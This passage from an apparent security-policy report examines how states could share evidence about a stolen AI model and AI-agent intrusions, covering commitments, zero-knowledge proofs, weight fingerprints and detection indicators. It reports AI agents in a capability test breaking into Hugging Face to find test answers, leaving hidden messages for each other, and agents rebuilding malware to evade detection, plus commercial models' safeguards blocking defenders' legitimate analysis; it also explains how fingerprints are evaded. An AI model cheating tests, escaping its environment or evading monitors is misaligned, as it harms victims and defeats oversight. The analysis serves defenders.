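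If A and B each wanted to add secret entries to a shared list, they could split the key so that every query needed a server in each country. Neither could then guess the other's entries on its own. But either could end the arrangement by switching off its server, much as one agency's departure removed most of the data from Automated Indicator Sharing.

Software could screen prompts with the same design by cutting each one into short runs of words and checking them against a hidden list. It would miss more rewording than embeddings do, and, like SecureDNA, it could be avoided altogether. Sherman and colleagues note that anyone can avoid DNA screening by buying a synthesizer for less than $50,000 or finding a laboratory that doesn't screen. Similarly, the hospital attackers run the stolen model on rented servers, where no company checks their prompts.

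### Committing to an explanation

A sender can also use a hash to prove later what it knew at the time, a technique cryptographers call a commitment. A writes a report on the root cause, adds a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and gives B only the hash. If A releases the report a year later, B can hash it and confirm that A hasn't changed a word.

Anthropic uses commitments for flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that over 99% of the flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model had no patch when the company announced the model on April 7, 2026, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. By November 2, the company's public ledger had 7,349 entries. At first an entry shows only a hash and a date. It also shows the flaw's severity after Anthropic reports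 the flaw to the software's maintainers, and the project's name once the agreed period of secrecy ends. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by November 2, and maintainers had patched 629 of them as far as it knew.

A dishonest sender could commit to several explanations and later reveal only the one that suited it. Anthropic leaves the hash of a withdrawn finding in the ledger and marks it as withdrawn, so readers can at least count the abandoned entries. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public, which is the only date an outsider can confirm.

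A commitment doesn't show that its contents are true. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 Claude findings they had reviewed, but nobody can tell from a hash whether a new finding would be confirmed. A hash also doesn't help B defend a hospital. It would mainly help A in a later dispute. If B accused A of inventing the criminal group to cover up A's own operation, A could release the report and show that it had held the same account from the start.

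### Proving that a flaw exists

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Google used one in March 2026 when it reported a more efficient way for future quantum computers to break the encryption that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, or about a twentieth of earlier estimates. Defenders needed the estimate to plan their move to safer encryption, so the team published it but withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the attack. Babbush and Neven (2026) say in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had also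 engaged with the US government about the disclosure.

The proof used a program that tested a secret circuit, which performs the main repeated step of the attack, on 9,024 random inputs. The program stopped with an error if any answer was wrong, and it counted the circuit's qubits and operations. Google ran it inside software that produced a short certificate showing that the program had run and given that result. Anyone could check the certificate without seeing the circuit. By the rule of three, passing every test means with 95% confidence that the circuit fails on fewer than about one in 3,000 inputs.

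Less than three weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a better result that was false. The security company had used faults in Google's testing program to produce a certificate for a circuit that supposedly needed none of the most resource-intensive operations. The real number was almost six million. Google's checker accepted the certificate. Google corrected the faults, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But if B accepted such a proof from A, it would have to trust the testing program, which B's engineers could examine for faults, and the software that issues the certificates, instead of trusting A's experts.

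The circuits did not stay secret for long. On June 1, Schrottenloher (2026) published similar ones in full in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, who had devised Google's improvement, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that Google's team had described the key technique in a paper on another subject four months before the proof, and that Schrottenloher had made the connection.

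Gidney thinks the secret would have come out anyway. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. The announcement also identifies the people who know the secret, whom someone could threaten. He concludes, "We should just publish openly." Others did take up the problem. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to build cheaper circuits for the same step. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports circuits from the competition that appear to need fewer resources than Google's stated limits, although the two groups count them differently. Google had already published the main idea, so this case is a poor test of how long a better-kept secret would last. It does show that a sender has to check its earlier publications as well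 as the proof.

In the hospital case, A could prove that some input crashes a particular version of the hospital software. B would then have a strong reason to refuse appointment requests from the internet until a patch arrived, even if it distrusted A. But B would also know which program to search for the flaw, and AI systems have made such searches much easier. Trail of Bits adds that defenders eventually need the technical details, so a proof can only postpone disclosure. Once the patch is public, A has little reason to use a proof.

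A could not prove the rest of the mechanism this way. A certificate covers only statements that a program can test, such as whether an input causes a crash. To investigate whether a certain training practice made the model good at intrusion, B would have to repeat the training.

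## Can a fingerprint find stolen model weights?

A can safely send B an ordinary hash of the stolen weights, but a hash finds only exact copies, and the criminals in the hospital case have already retrained the model. Researchers have developed weight fingerprints that test whether one model derives from another, even after someone has altered it. Fingerprints find far more copies than hashes do, but they can raise false alarms, and some reveal facts about A's model.

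### What a hash can match

A model's weights consist of hundreds or thousands of blocks of numbers, called tensors, which developers usually spread over many files. Suppose the stolen model processes text in 80 successive stages, called layers. If each layer has nine tensors and three more are outside the layers, the model has 9 × 80 + 3 = 723 tensors. The company stores two layers in each of 40 files and puts the three extra tensors in the first and last files.

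A could send B one hash of all the files joined together, a hash of each file, or a hash of the numbers in each tensor.

| What the criminals do to the model | Whole-model hash | File hashes that match | Tensor hashes that match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy it unchanged | Matches | 40 of 40 | 723 of 723 |
| Save the same numbers in 60 smaller files | No match | 0 | 723 |
| Retrain one layer | No match | 39 | 714 |
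| Compress every tensor | No match | 0 | 0 |

Retraining usually adjusts every layer a little, which would change all 723 hashes. But developers often save the changes in a small add-on file, called an adapter, and leave the original files alone. If the criminals did that and didn't otherwise alter the original files, every hash would still match.

Compression, or quantization, stores each number with fewer digits. The criminals have a good reason to compress the model even if they don't know about hashes, because a smaller model runs on fewer chips. Compression tools often leave a few small tensors unchanged, so B might still find a few matches. Making a tiny change to every tensor would remove those too.

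In 2024 an outsider posted Miqu, a compressed model from the French company Mistral. The model spread after a leak on the message board 4chan, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Users could only speculate about its origin until Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed it. In VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access and described the leaked file as "quantised (and watermarked)". A hash of the compressed version would have matched that file, but a hash of Mistral's uncompressed original would not have. A company that gives out several versions of a model should therefore keep hashes of all of them.

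The whole-model hash reveals nothing about the model's design, but the list of 723 tensor hashes reveals a little, because an engineer who knows that popular designs have nine tensors per layer can work out that the model has 80 layers. B could also hash the tensors of public models to see whether A's company had reused any of them. If B's intelligence services had secretly obtained a copy of the weights, a match would confirm that it was genuine.

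### Comparing altered models

The simplest weight fingerprint compares two models' weights position by position and gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones. Light retraining barely changes the score. But a thief can reorder the weights without changing the model's answers, which makes a position-by-position comparison unreliable. Other tests compare combinations of weights that reordering doesn't change, or give both models the same inputs and compare their internal activity.

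Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six tests on 56 models from seven families. The models included retrained and compressed versions, and mergers, which combine the weights of several models. Each test treated a score of 0.5 or more as a match. Most tests were run on 98 related pairs, which should match, and 672 unrelated pairs, which should not. The team also ran the tests on versions of Meta's Llama 2 that other developers had retrained heavily or pruned (made smaller by removing parts of the model).

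| Test | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched | Lowest score after retraining | Lowest score after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCS | Weights, position by position | 91.7% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 93.9% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| REEF | Activity at one layer | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| CREF | Activity in response to chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% | 0.99 | 0.69 |
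| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired inputs | 100% | 71.4% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| TrFP | How much each layer changes the activity | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.88 |

PCS and ICS raised no false alarms but missed copies that had changed a lot. Their lowest scores after retraining came from models that developers had trained on another 500 billion to 700 billion tokens. Removing a model's refusals takes much less training than that, and all six tests scored above 0.99 on a version retrained on 370 million tokens. Some tests did worse on compressed models. PCS could not process them at all, and the ICS score for one of the three fell to 0.007.

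REEF, CREF and AttnDiff found all 98 related pairs, but they also matched most of the unrelated ones. REEF missed one of the pruned copies of Llama 2, which scored 0.42. Tang and colleagues traced part of the problem to a standard similarity measure that gives inflated scores when a test uses few inputs and the model's internal activity has many dimensions. With 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, it gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976, while a corrected version gave 0.001. Even with the correction, seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another, probably because models trained on similar text develop similar internal activity. One small model from Alibaba's Qwen series scored higher against a separately trained Qwen model than against its own retrained version.

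A test that gives almost every model a high score can look excellent when its developers try it on pruned copies, even if it can't tell those copies from unrelated models. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports scores of at least 0.9879 for every pruned copy, and Tang and colleagues got similar results on pruning. A stricter threshold would help AttnDiff, since related pairs averaged 0.988 and unrelated pairs 0.751.

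Tang and colleagues developed TrFP themselves, so someone else needs to confirm its perfect result. However, they also developed CREF, and they reported its failure as plainly as the others. TrFP's average score was well above the threshold after both compression (0.88) and merging (0.81).

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, made a fairer comparison in one respect, because they reported the share of related models each test caught when it wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones. A test based on gradients caught 37.4%, REEF 63.4%, and HuRef, the project that produced PCS and ICS, 94.3%. A test by Yoon and colleagues caught 99.2%, and their own test, MDIR, caught 100%. The test in *SELF* (2025) recognized pruned and merged models, as well as heavily retrained ones that HuRef missed.

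### Ruling out coincidence

MDIR gives a probability instead of a similarity score. It starts with the embedding table, in which a model stores a row of *d* numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The test finds the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's, then computes a score *t*, which can't exceed *d*, for how close that rotation is to a reordering of the columns.

If the models are unrelated, *t* for any one reordering behaves roughly like a draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a score as high as *t* is then about e^(−*t*²/2). Since the test looks for the best of all *d*! possible reorderings, Zhang and Goldstein multiply by that number:

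*p* = *d*! × e^(−*t*²/2)

For a table with 4,096 columns, *d*! is about e^29,979. A score of 245 is 6% of the maximum, but it puts *p* below one in a trillion. Light retraining leaves the score far above 245, so chance can't explain a typical copy's score. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of disguises might still escape the test.

A very small *p*-value does not rule out a shared ancestor. Two companies that each build on the same public model will match each other even if neither stole anything. Mistral trained Miqu from Llama 2, for example, so a fingerprint of Miqu could also match many legitimate descendants of Llama 2.

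A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it can be to agree on a match. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights vary in four matrices in each layer. The pattern across layers in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had an average correlation of 0.927 with the pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Among 12 models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. The team, which published as HonestAGI, concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's.

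Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the copying claim a day after the paper appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab said it had developed the model independently. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

The method should be taken seriously, given its 99.2% result in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. But 12 models make only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.927. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. An outsider would need Huawei's training records to settle the question. B would have the same problem if A claimed that a model on a server in B came from A's company, and B's own companies might be the suspects.

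### Marks placed in training

A company can also plant a watermark in its model before anyone steals it. A common method is to train the model to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret question. The company can then ask that question of any service it suspects of running the model. Another method gives answers on certain subjects a faint statistical pattern that only the company knows how to find. A's company can't add either kind of watermark to the criminals' copy after the theft.

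Developers usually test whether these marks survive ordinary changes to the model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports marks that survived compression and, in most models tested, came through further training nearly intact. *EverTracer* (2025) tests a mark against pruning of 5% to 20% of the model and several ways of merging. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests mergers in which the marked model contributes as little as 10% of the weights.

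Someone hiding a stolen model will do more than retrain it on unrelated text. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests ten fingerprinting methods against a dishonest host who has the weights, knows the marking method and controls what users receive, but doesn't know the secret questions. Two of the methods look for natural quirks instead of planted marks. The host defeated every check for eight methods, 94% of checks for another and 65% for the last, while the model remained useful to ordinary customers.

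Even if 65% of checks fail, an owner who prepared many secret questions could still identify the model, provided that unrelated models almost never pass a check by accident. If each check succeeds 35% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.65^10, or about 99%.

### Testing a model by its answers

Tests that examine a model's answers don't require access to its weights. In 2024, critics used such tests to show that Llama3-V, which its makers had presented as their own model, derived from the Chinese model MiniCPM. They checked whether Llama3-V could read rare inscriptions on ancient oracle bones, a skill MiniCPM had acquired from unusual training data. The makers later withdrew Llama3-V.

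Most models have no such quirk, so the usual approach is to check whether two models give similar answers more often than expected. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that heavy retraining may change a copy's answers so much that it no longer resembles the original, while two independent models may happen to agree. Demanding stronger evidence reduces false matches, and asking more questions makes it easier to detect real ones. But more questions do not help if independent models really are alike, and Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

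*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests with exact probabilities of a false match, including one that can attribute a piece of text to a particular model or its descendants. That could be useful in the hospital case, where outsiders cannot query the criminals' model but it has left scripts on hospital machines. A few scripts probably would not contain enough text for the test.

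*Stemma* (2026), another answer-based test, needs only text answers from the suspect model, but it assumes that nobody has adapted the model to evade it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which also tests answers, found that an attacker who knew the secret test prompts could evade detection completely. When the attacker knew only how the method worked, nearly all the suspect models remained detectable.

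All of these methods are designed to detect copied or adapted weights. A competitor can instead train its own model on the answers of another company's model, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a US advisory accusing six Chinese companies of doing this with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A search for stolen weights would find nothing in these cases, because the weights never left the original company.

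### Searching three million models

A test that is right 99% of the time can still be nearly useless for searching a large collection. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a public model-sharing site, says it had more than 2 million models in 2025. Public model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026).

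Let *N* be the number of models, *n* the number of stolen copies among them, *t* the share of copies that the test finds and *f* the share of innocent models that it wrongly matches. The proportion of matches that are real copies is

*nt* / (*nt* + (*N* − *n*)*f*)

Suppose 100 of the 2.96 million models are altered copies of the stolen one, and the test finds all of them.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent models matched | Share of matches that are real |
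| --- | --- | --- |
| 71.4% (AttnDiff in Tang and colleagues' test) | 2.1 million | 0.005% |
| 1% | 29,599 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 296 | 25% |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 97% |

So at the 1% false-alarm rate that Zhang and Goldstein used to compare tests, a hub would have to sort through almost 300 innocent models for each stolen copy. TrFP raised no false alarms in 672 unrelated pairs, but by the rule of three, that is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 0.45%, or about 13,000 of the hub's models. The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because all 672 pairs came from the same seven families.

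With MDIR's probability formula, a hub could set the threshold at one in a billion and expect no accidental matches. MDIR also takes little compute, since it can start with a single table from each model, whereas TrFP has to run the model.

Models built from the same base model cause a different problem. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 models built on Qwen, 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories, which implies about 32,000 Llama repositories. If a stolen model began as a version of Llama, a fingerprint might correctly match thousands of them without giving the hub any evidence of theft. A test that mistakenly matched the original Qwen model would probably also mistakenly match many of the models built on it.

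A hub can greatly shrink the search by checking only models uploaded after the theft. The growth between January and August was roughly 2,500 models a day, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 25 false matches daily. A few analysts could check those with a slower test. The hub could also skip small models at first, since a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, though a heavily pruned copy would be smaller.

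### What B could learn from the fingerprint

B can learn how many layers a model has from the size of its fingerprint alone. Tang and colleagues list the size of each test's fingerprint for several models. One of these tests, TrFP, records three numbers per layer for each of 200 inputs. At four bytes a number, the 76,800-byte fingerprint of the smallest Llama 2 model implies 76,800 / (200 × 3 × 4) = 32 layers. The fingerprints of two much larger Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are the same size and imply 61 layers in each.

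REEF's fingerprint reveals a model's width, meaning how many numbers each layer passes to the next. The fingerprint file for DeepSeek-V3 is 5,734,400 bytes, and dividing that by 200 inputs and four bytes per number gives a width of 7,168. From the width *d* and the number of layers *L*, B could estimate that an ordinary model has about 12*Ld*² weights. That gives 6.4 billion for the smallest Llama 2 model, which has about 7 billion. The estimate fails for models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3, where it gives 38 billion instead of 671 billion.

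PCS would be the worst choice for A, because its fingerprint is the complete set of weights. ICS reduces this to about 400 megabytes of weight combinations, and MDIR needs at least the embedding table, which shows the model's width and vocabulary size. Yoon and colleagues' pattern has only four numbers per layer, but B could compare it with public models and learn whether A's company had built on one of them, or on an earlier model of its own.

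To run most of the activity and answer tests, B would need the inputs or secret questions as well as the stored fingerprint. Someone would need those same inputs or questions to strip the mark. Tang and colleagues tested this on two small models. When they trained a model to evade TrFP on a known set of inputs, its score on those inputs fell almost to −1, but its score on a different, secret set stayed above 0.5. Stronger evasion training damaged the model's abilities more than it lowered the score on the secret set.

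A could therefore give B one set of inputs and keep another. If B's set reached the criminals and they trained the model to evade it, the set A kept would probably still work. However, the two sets in the experiment came from different collections of text, and A's set might be less likely to keep working if both came from the same collection. A could also give B secret questions a few at a time and keep the rest.

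Once B knows a planted mark, it can also forge it. B could train the same odd answer into its own model, use that model in an attack and blame A's company. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary fingerprints are vulnerable to false ownership claims, and Yoon and colleagues mention attacks that imitate a company's watermark to frame it. A could also cheat by sending a "fingerprint" that matched a leading model in B. Before acting on a match, B should run the test on several thousand public models of known origin, much as it would run an unfamiliar detection signature over old files.

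A can avoid most of these risks for public models by doing the search itself. Anyone can download the models on a public hub, so A can check them without giving B a fingerprint. A needs B's help only for files on private servers in B. B's cloud companies could run TrFP's inputs through a suspect model and send the result to A for comparison, but A would then learn something about every customer's model that they tested.

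### After a match

Model hubs can search most easily, because they already hold the files in readable form and can check each upload before publishing it. Cloud companies would be more useful in the hospital case, since the criminals rent servers and have no reason to publish the weights. But customers can encrypt their disks, and many would object to a company examining their models on behalf of a foreign government.

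The chip that runs a model has to be able to read its weights, so a company that operates AI chips might be able to test the weights in memory. This would be more intrusive than searching stored files, and some chips have security features designed to prevent it. Inspecting one suspicious account under a court order would be easier to justify than inspecting every customer. If A has already told B which accounts paid for the servers, B's cloud companies can inspect those first.

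When a cloud company finds a match, it can shut down the server and keep the disk and payment records for the police. That could interrupt the attacks and help identify the criminals. But the criminals need only one other copy to continue, and copying a 500-gigabyte model to another company's servers takes just over an hour at a billion bits a second.

Removing a file from a public hub helps only if hardly anyone has downloaded it. Users were already running and testing Miqu before Mensch confirmed where it came from, and his confirmation did not recover their copies. If the hospital attackers move the weights to machines they own, B has no files to search and no service to query, so it can only look for what the model does inside its hospitals' networks.

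## Can the behavior of AI agents be turned into indicators?

B can look for the stolen model inside its hospitals' networks only if it knows how an AI agent behaves during a break-in. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions with little human direction. Two attacks by such agents help show whether investigators can pass that knowledge on. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign without publishing any indicators. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several companies released artifacts in stages over six weeks.

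### What defenders received, and when

Anthropic suspects that a state sponsored the 2025 campaign, in which a group the company calls GTG-1002 used its Claude models to run attacks largely autonomously. Critics objected that without indicators, defenders could not check the company's account or search their own records for the same attackers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, lists indicators for several groups, including network addresses, domains and Telegram groups. For a network of fake dating apps, it gives the operators' domains, one network address and the names of two mobile apps. Anthropic separately sent Apple and Google the indicators that concerned their app stores. One possible defense of omitting indicators is that they would have been of little use, because attackers increasingly rely on public tools. The report describes two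 unconnected groups that used free frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of the software needed to run attacks with AI agents. A signature for PentAGI would also flag security testers.

OpenAI did not intend the attack on Hugging Face. It was testing its models' hacking skills, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The company didn't yet know which model had attacked it. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

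Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27. A companion page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), shows the agents' techniques as the company observed them but removes or disguises credentials, hostnames and indicators. This is nearly the opposite of warning with detection artifacts, which would share the indicators without explaining the techniques.

Other companies filled some of the gap. Elastic, which sells security software, matched its existing detection rules to each stage of the attack. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, published an analysis of two public repositories it had found, where the agents stored their working files. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noted on July 28 that JFrog had released a new version of Artifactory, the package-storage program whose flaws the agents had used to reach the internet. The release notes credited OpenAI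 staff with finding eight flaws.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | What other defenders could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's advice to replace access tokens | Replace them immediately |
| July 21 | OpenAI's admission that its models were involved | Very little, since it did not name the flawed program |
| July 27 | Hugging Face's account of the agents' techniques | Look for similar behavior |
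| By July 28 | JFrog's new version of Artifactory | Install it |
| After July 27 | Elastic's list of rules and HiddenLayer's analysis of the files | Turn on the rules and study the agents' tools |
| August 26 | OpenAI's full account, including its models' training | Check whether their own models had learned similar habits |

The advice to replace tokens came 41 days before the full account and did not depend on it, because a new token shuts out anyone who stole the old one. But Hugging Face did explain part of the mechanism in its July 16 notice, saying that a malicious dataset had run code on its machines and that the company had fixed the two flaws responsible.

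### Two investigations of the same attack

The most useful exchange of indicators in the case was private. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's staff to an outside storage account that its agents had been using. The staff found Hugging Face credentials there and told Hugging Face on July 20.

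Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Both companies inferred from those matches that they were probably investigating a single attack, before either understood why the agents had done it.

If Hugging Face had published hashes of the stolen credentials on July 16, OpenAI could have searched its own files for matches. This might have prevented some damage, because agents in OpenAI's research environment were still gaining new privileges on July 19. Nobody could have recovered the access tokens from their hashes by guessing, because tokens, unlike network addresses, are long random strings. But OpenAI would still have needed a reason to search, and a company that sees itself as a possible victim may not look for evidence that it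 is the source.

In the hospital case, A could send B hashes of the login tokens that the criminals stole in A. If a token matching one of these hashes turned up on a captured machine in B, the same group was probably responsible. The match would remain valid after the group replaced its servers and programs, but it would not block an attack.

### Many weak signals

Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion by correlating signals, using language models to sort through its security records. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reports that the agents' early probes were each too minor to trigger a response. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of "thousands of low-signal events across several systems", with the one successful path hidden among the failures. Hugging Face's system also did not rate the alert as critical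 or call in the on-call team, which delayed the company's response.

An invented example shows why combining weak signals works. Suppose B's hospitals have 20,000 machines, and on a normal day 2% of them have a server program that opens a command window, 2% read stored passwords, and 5% contact a website that nobody there has visited before. Checking every machine that did any of these things would mean investigating well over 1,000 a day. If the events are independent, only 0.4 machines a day would do all three (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 20,000).

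Requiring all three signals also makes it easier to miss an attack. If each one appears in 80% of real intrusions, all three appear in 51%. Requiring any two would catch 90% but would produce about 47 false alarms a day. An attacker who spread the steps over several machines would evade both rules unless B combined records from different machines.

B could reuse A's choice of signals but not A's thresholds. Opening a command window may be rare on a hospital's appointment server but constant on a software company's machines. Events are also rarely independent, since a single routine software update might do all three things. B would have to measure how often each signal occurs on its own networks, as it would before using any unfamiliar detection signature.

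Elastic recommends concentrating on four outcomes: a server program starting a tool it has no reason to use, something collecting credentials, someone using those credentials in an unusual way, and a new program contacting an unusual destination. Elastic gives no detection rate for its rules and says they do not cover every variation the agents tried. It replayed the attack through its correlation software, but with mock data based on public reports. No published test appears to have measured how many attacks by AI agents such rules catch, or how many false alarms they raise in a working hospital or company.

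People also have to interpret the signals correctly. On June 27, more than a week before the agents reached Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were scanning the research network and leaving one another messages in Artifactory. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A second alert on July 5 revealed that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the server offline and repaired it, but resumed testing on July 7, before its incident managers understood why the messages mattered. OpenAI's staff had better information than B would get from A, so A should at least say which signals require a hospital to disconnect a machine.

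An AI agent's trail can also contain false evidence. SANS Institute describes more than 17,000 events mixed with the agents' monologues and test code that looked like real tools for hiding an intrusion. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell the test code from real tools. If A automatically turned such a trail into a list of indicators, the list it sent to B might include files and addresses that had no part in the attack.

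B may also struggle to analyze what it receives. Hugging Face first tried to study the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran the model on its own machines. B's hospitals would probably have the same problem if they gave the scripts in A's warning to a commercial chatbot.

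### Why fixed indicators expire sooner

Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that automated its response to having its malware detected. AI agents checked whether security products had started detecting the group's programs. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt the programs until the products no longer recognized them, then staged the new versions for use. Some of the programs also froze the victim's security updates so the machine would never receive new signatures.

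Anthropic says that "at least in theory" an attacker could now evade detections faster than defenders create them, but it does not report how long a rebuild took. The agents could react only to signatures in products the group could test its programs against. If A sent a signature privately and B's hospitals loaded it into their own equipment, the hospital attackers would learn of it only when an attack failed. If A gave the same signature to antivirus companies, an automated check might reveal it to them within hours.

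HiddenLayer's files show how many different tools agents can create in a short time. According to HiddenLayer's *Dead drops in public*, published in SC Media, the company recovered 510 of the 544 files it had cataloged (its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* gives the total as 547). The agents uploaded the files over eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the campaign. The files include the source code of dozens of separately named groups of tools and four systems for controlling captured machines, so a hash of any one tool would have been of little use to the next victim.

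Network addresses were also poor indicators. The agents ran one control system through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. A script on each captured machine fetched new instructions from the dataset every five seconds and uploaded results to it. The agents also passed data through public testing and screenshot services. Listing those sites as hostile would have the same drawback as listing GitHub or Dropbox, and the agents could switch to another service.

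The timing of the script's requests was a more useful indicator than their destination. The script sent one request every five seconds, a rate of 17,280 a day, and people don't browse websites that way. But legitimate monitoring programs do send requests like this, and an attacker can easily make the intervals irregular.

### Which patterns may last longer

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs of an AI-driven attack, including parallel actions, repeated actions, invented log entries, and paths that no human would choose. Elastic also lists skillful steps followed by malformed commands, and searches that mention the test the agents were taking. Some of these signs come from weaknesses that attackers can fix.

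| Pattern | Why it appeared in July | How an attacker could avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches for test answers | The agents were trying to cheat on a test | Criminals would have no reason to make such searches |
| Repeating a step that had already worked | Agents worked in parallel or lost track of earlier work | Give them a shared memory |
| Thousands of varied attempts a day | Trying another path is cheap | Slow the agents down |
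| One stolen credential in use from several places | The agents shared credentials | Steal a separate credential for each agent |
| Collecting credentials and then using them in unusual ways | The agents needed wider access | Find a way in that requires no credentials |

Attackers have already begun to fix their agents' loss of memory between sessions. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that saved its target lists, stolen credentials and instructions so that its agents could resume where they had stopped. Elastic recommends using agents' odd habits only as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking.

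Pace is harder to hide, but it isn't a good indicator alone. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for July 11, the busiest day, and 1,130 for July 13. On average, that is one every 11 seconds and one every 76 seconds. Ordinary automated software works much faster. The agents stood out for how quickly they replaced a failed method with a different one. A's indicator in the hospital case, logins adjusted within seconds to the last error message, describes this pattern.

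An attacker could make each agent wait five minutes after a failure, which would limit it to 288 attempts a day. Running 100 agents on separate machines would bring the total back to 28,800, but the agents would have to share what they learned or waste much of their effort repeating one another's failures. Sharing leaves traces. OpenAI's agents left messages in files and later in folder names, and OpenAI shut down 311 repositories used for this during the cleanup. Another group might send encrypted messages through its own servers, so B would do better to look for the results of sharing, such as one credential suddenly being used from many addresses.

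Patterns that follow from the attackers' goals should last longest. Anthropic found that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen credentials, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, as human attackers do, but more quickly and against more targets. A rule can detect the theft and use of credentials whether or not an AI agent is responsible.

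Even a lasting pattern is useful only if B prepares in time. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative control across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A criminal group described in Anthropic's report needed about three hours to get from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Before an attack, B's hospitals would have to load A's rules and decide which alerts justify disconnecting a machine without waiting for a manager.

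### Decoys

A decoy is a fake password, account or server that has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is a strong sign of an intruder. Defenders don't need to work out what normal behavior looks like, which is the main difficulty with weak signals. Decoys can also help locate the intruder. If every machine holds a different decoy password, defenders can tell which machine the password came from when the intruder tries it.

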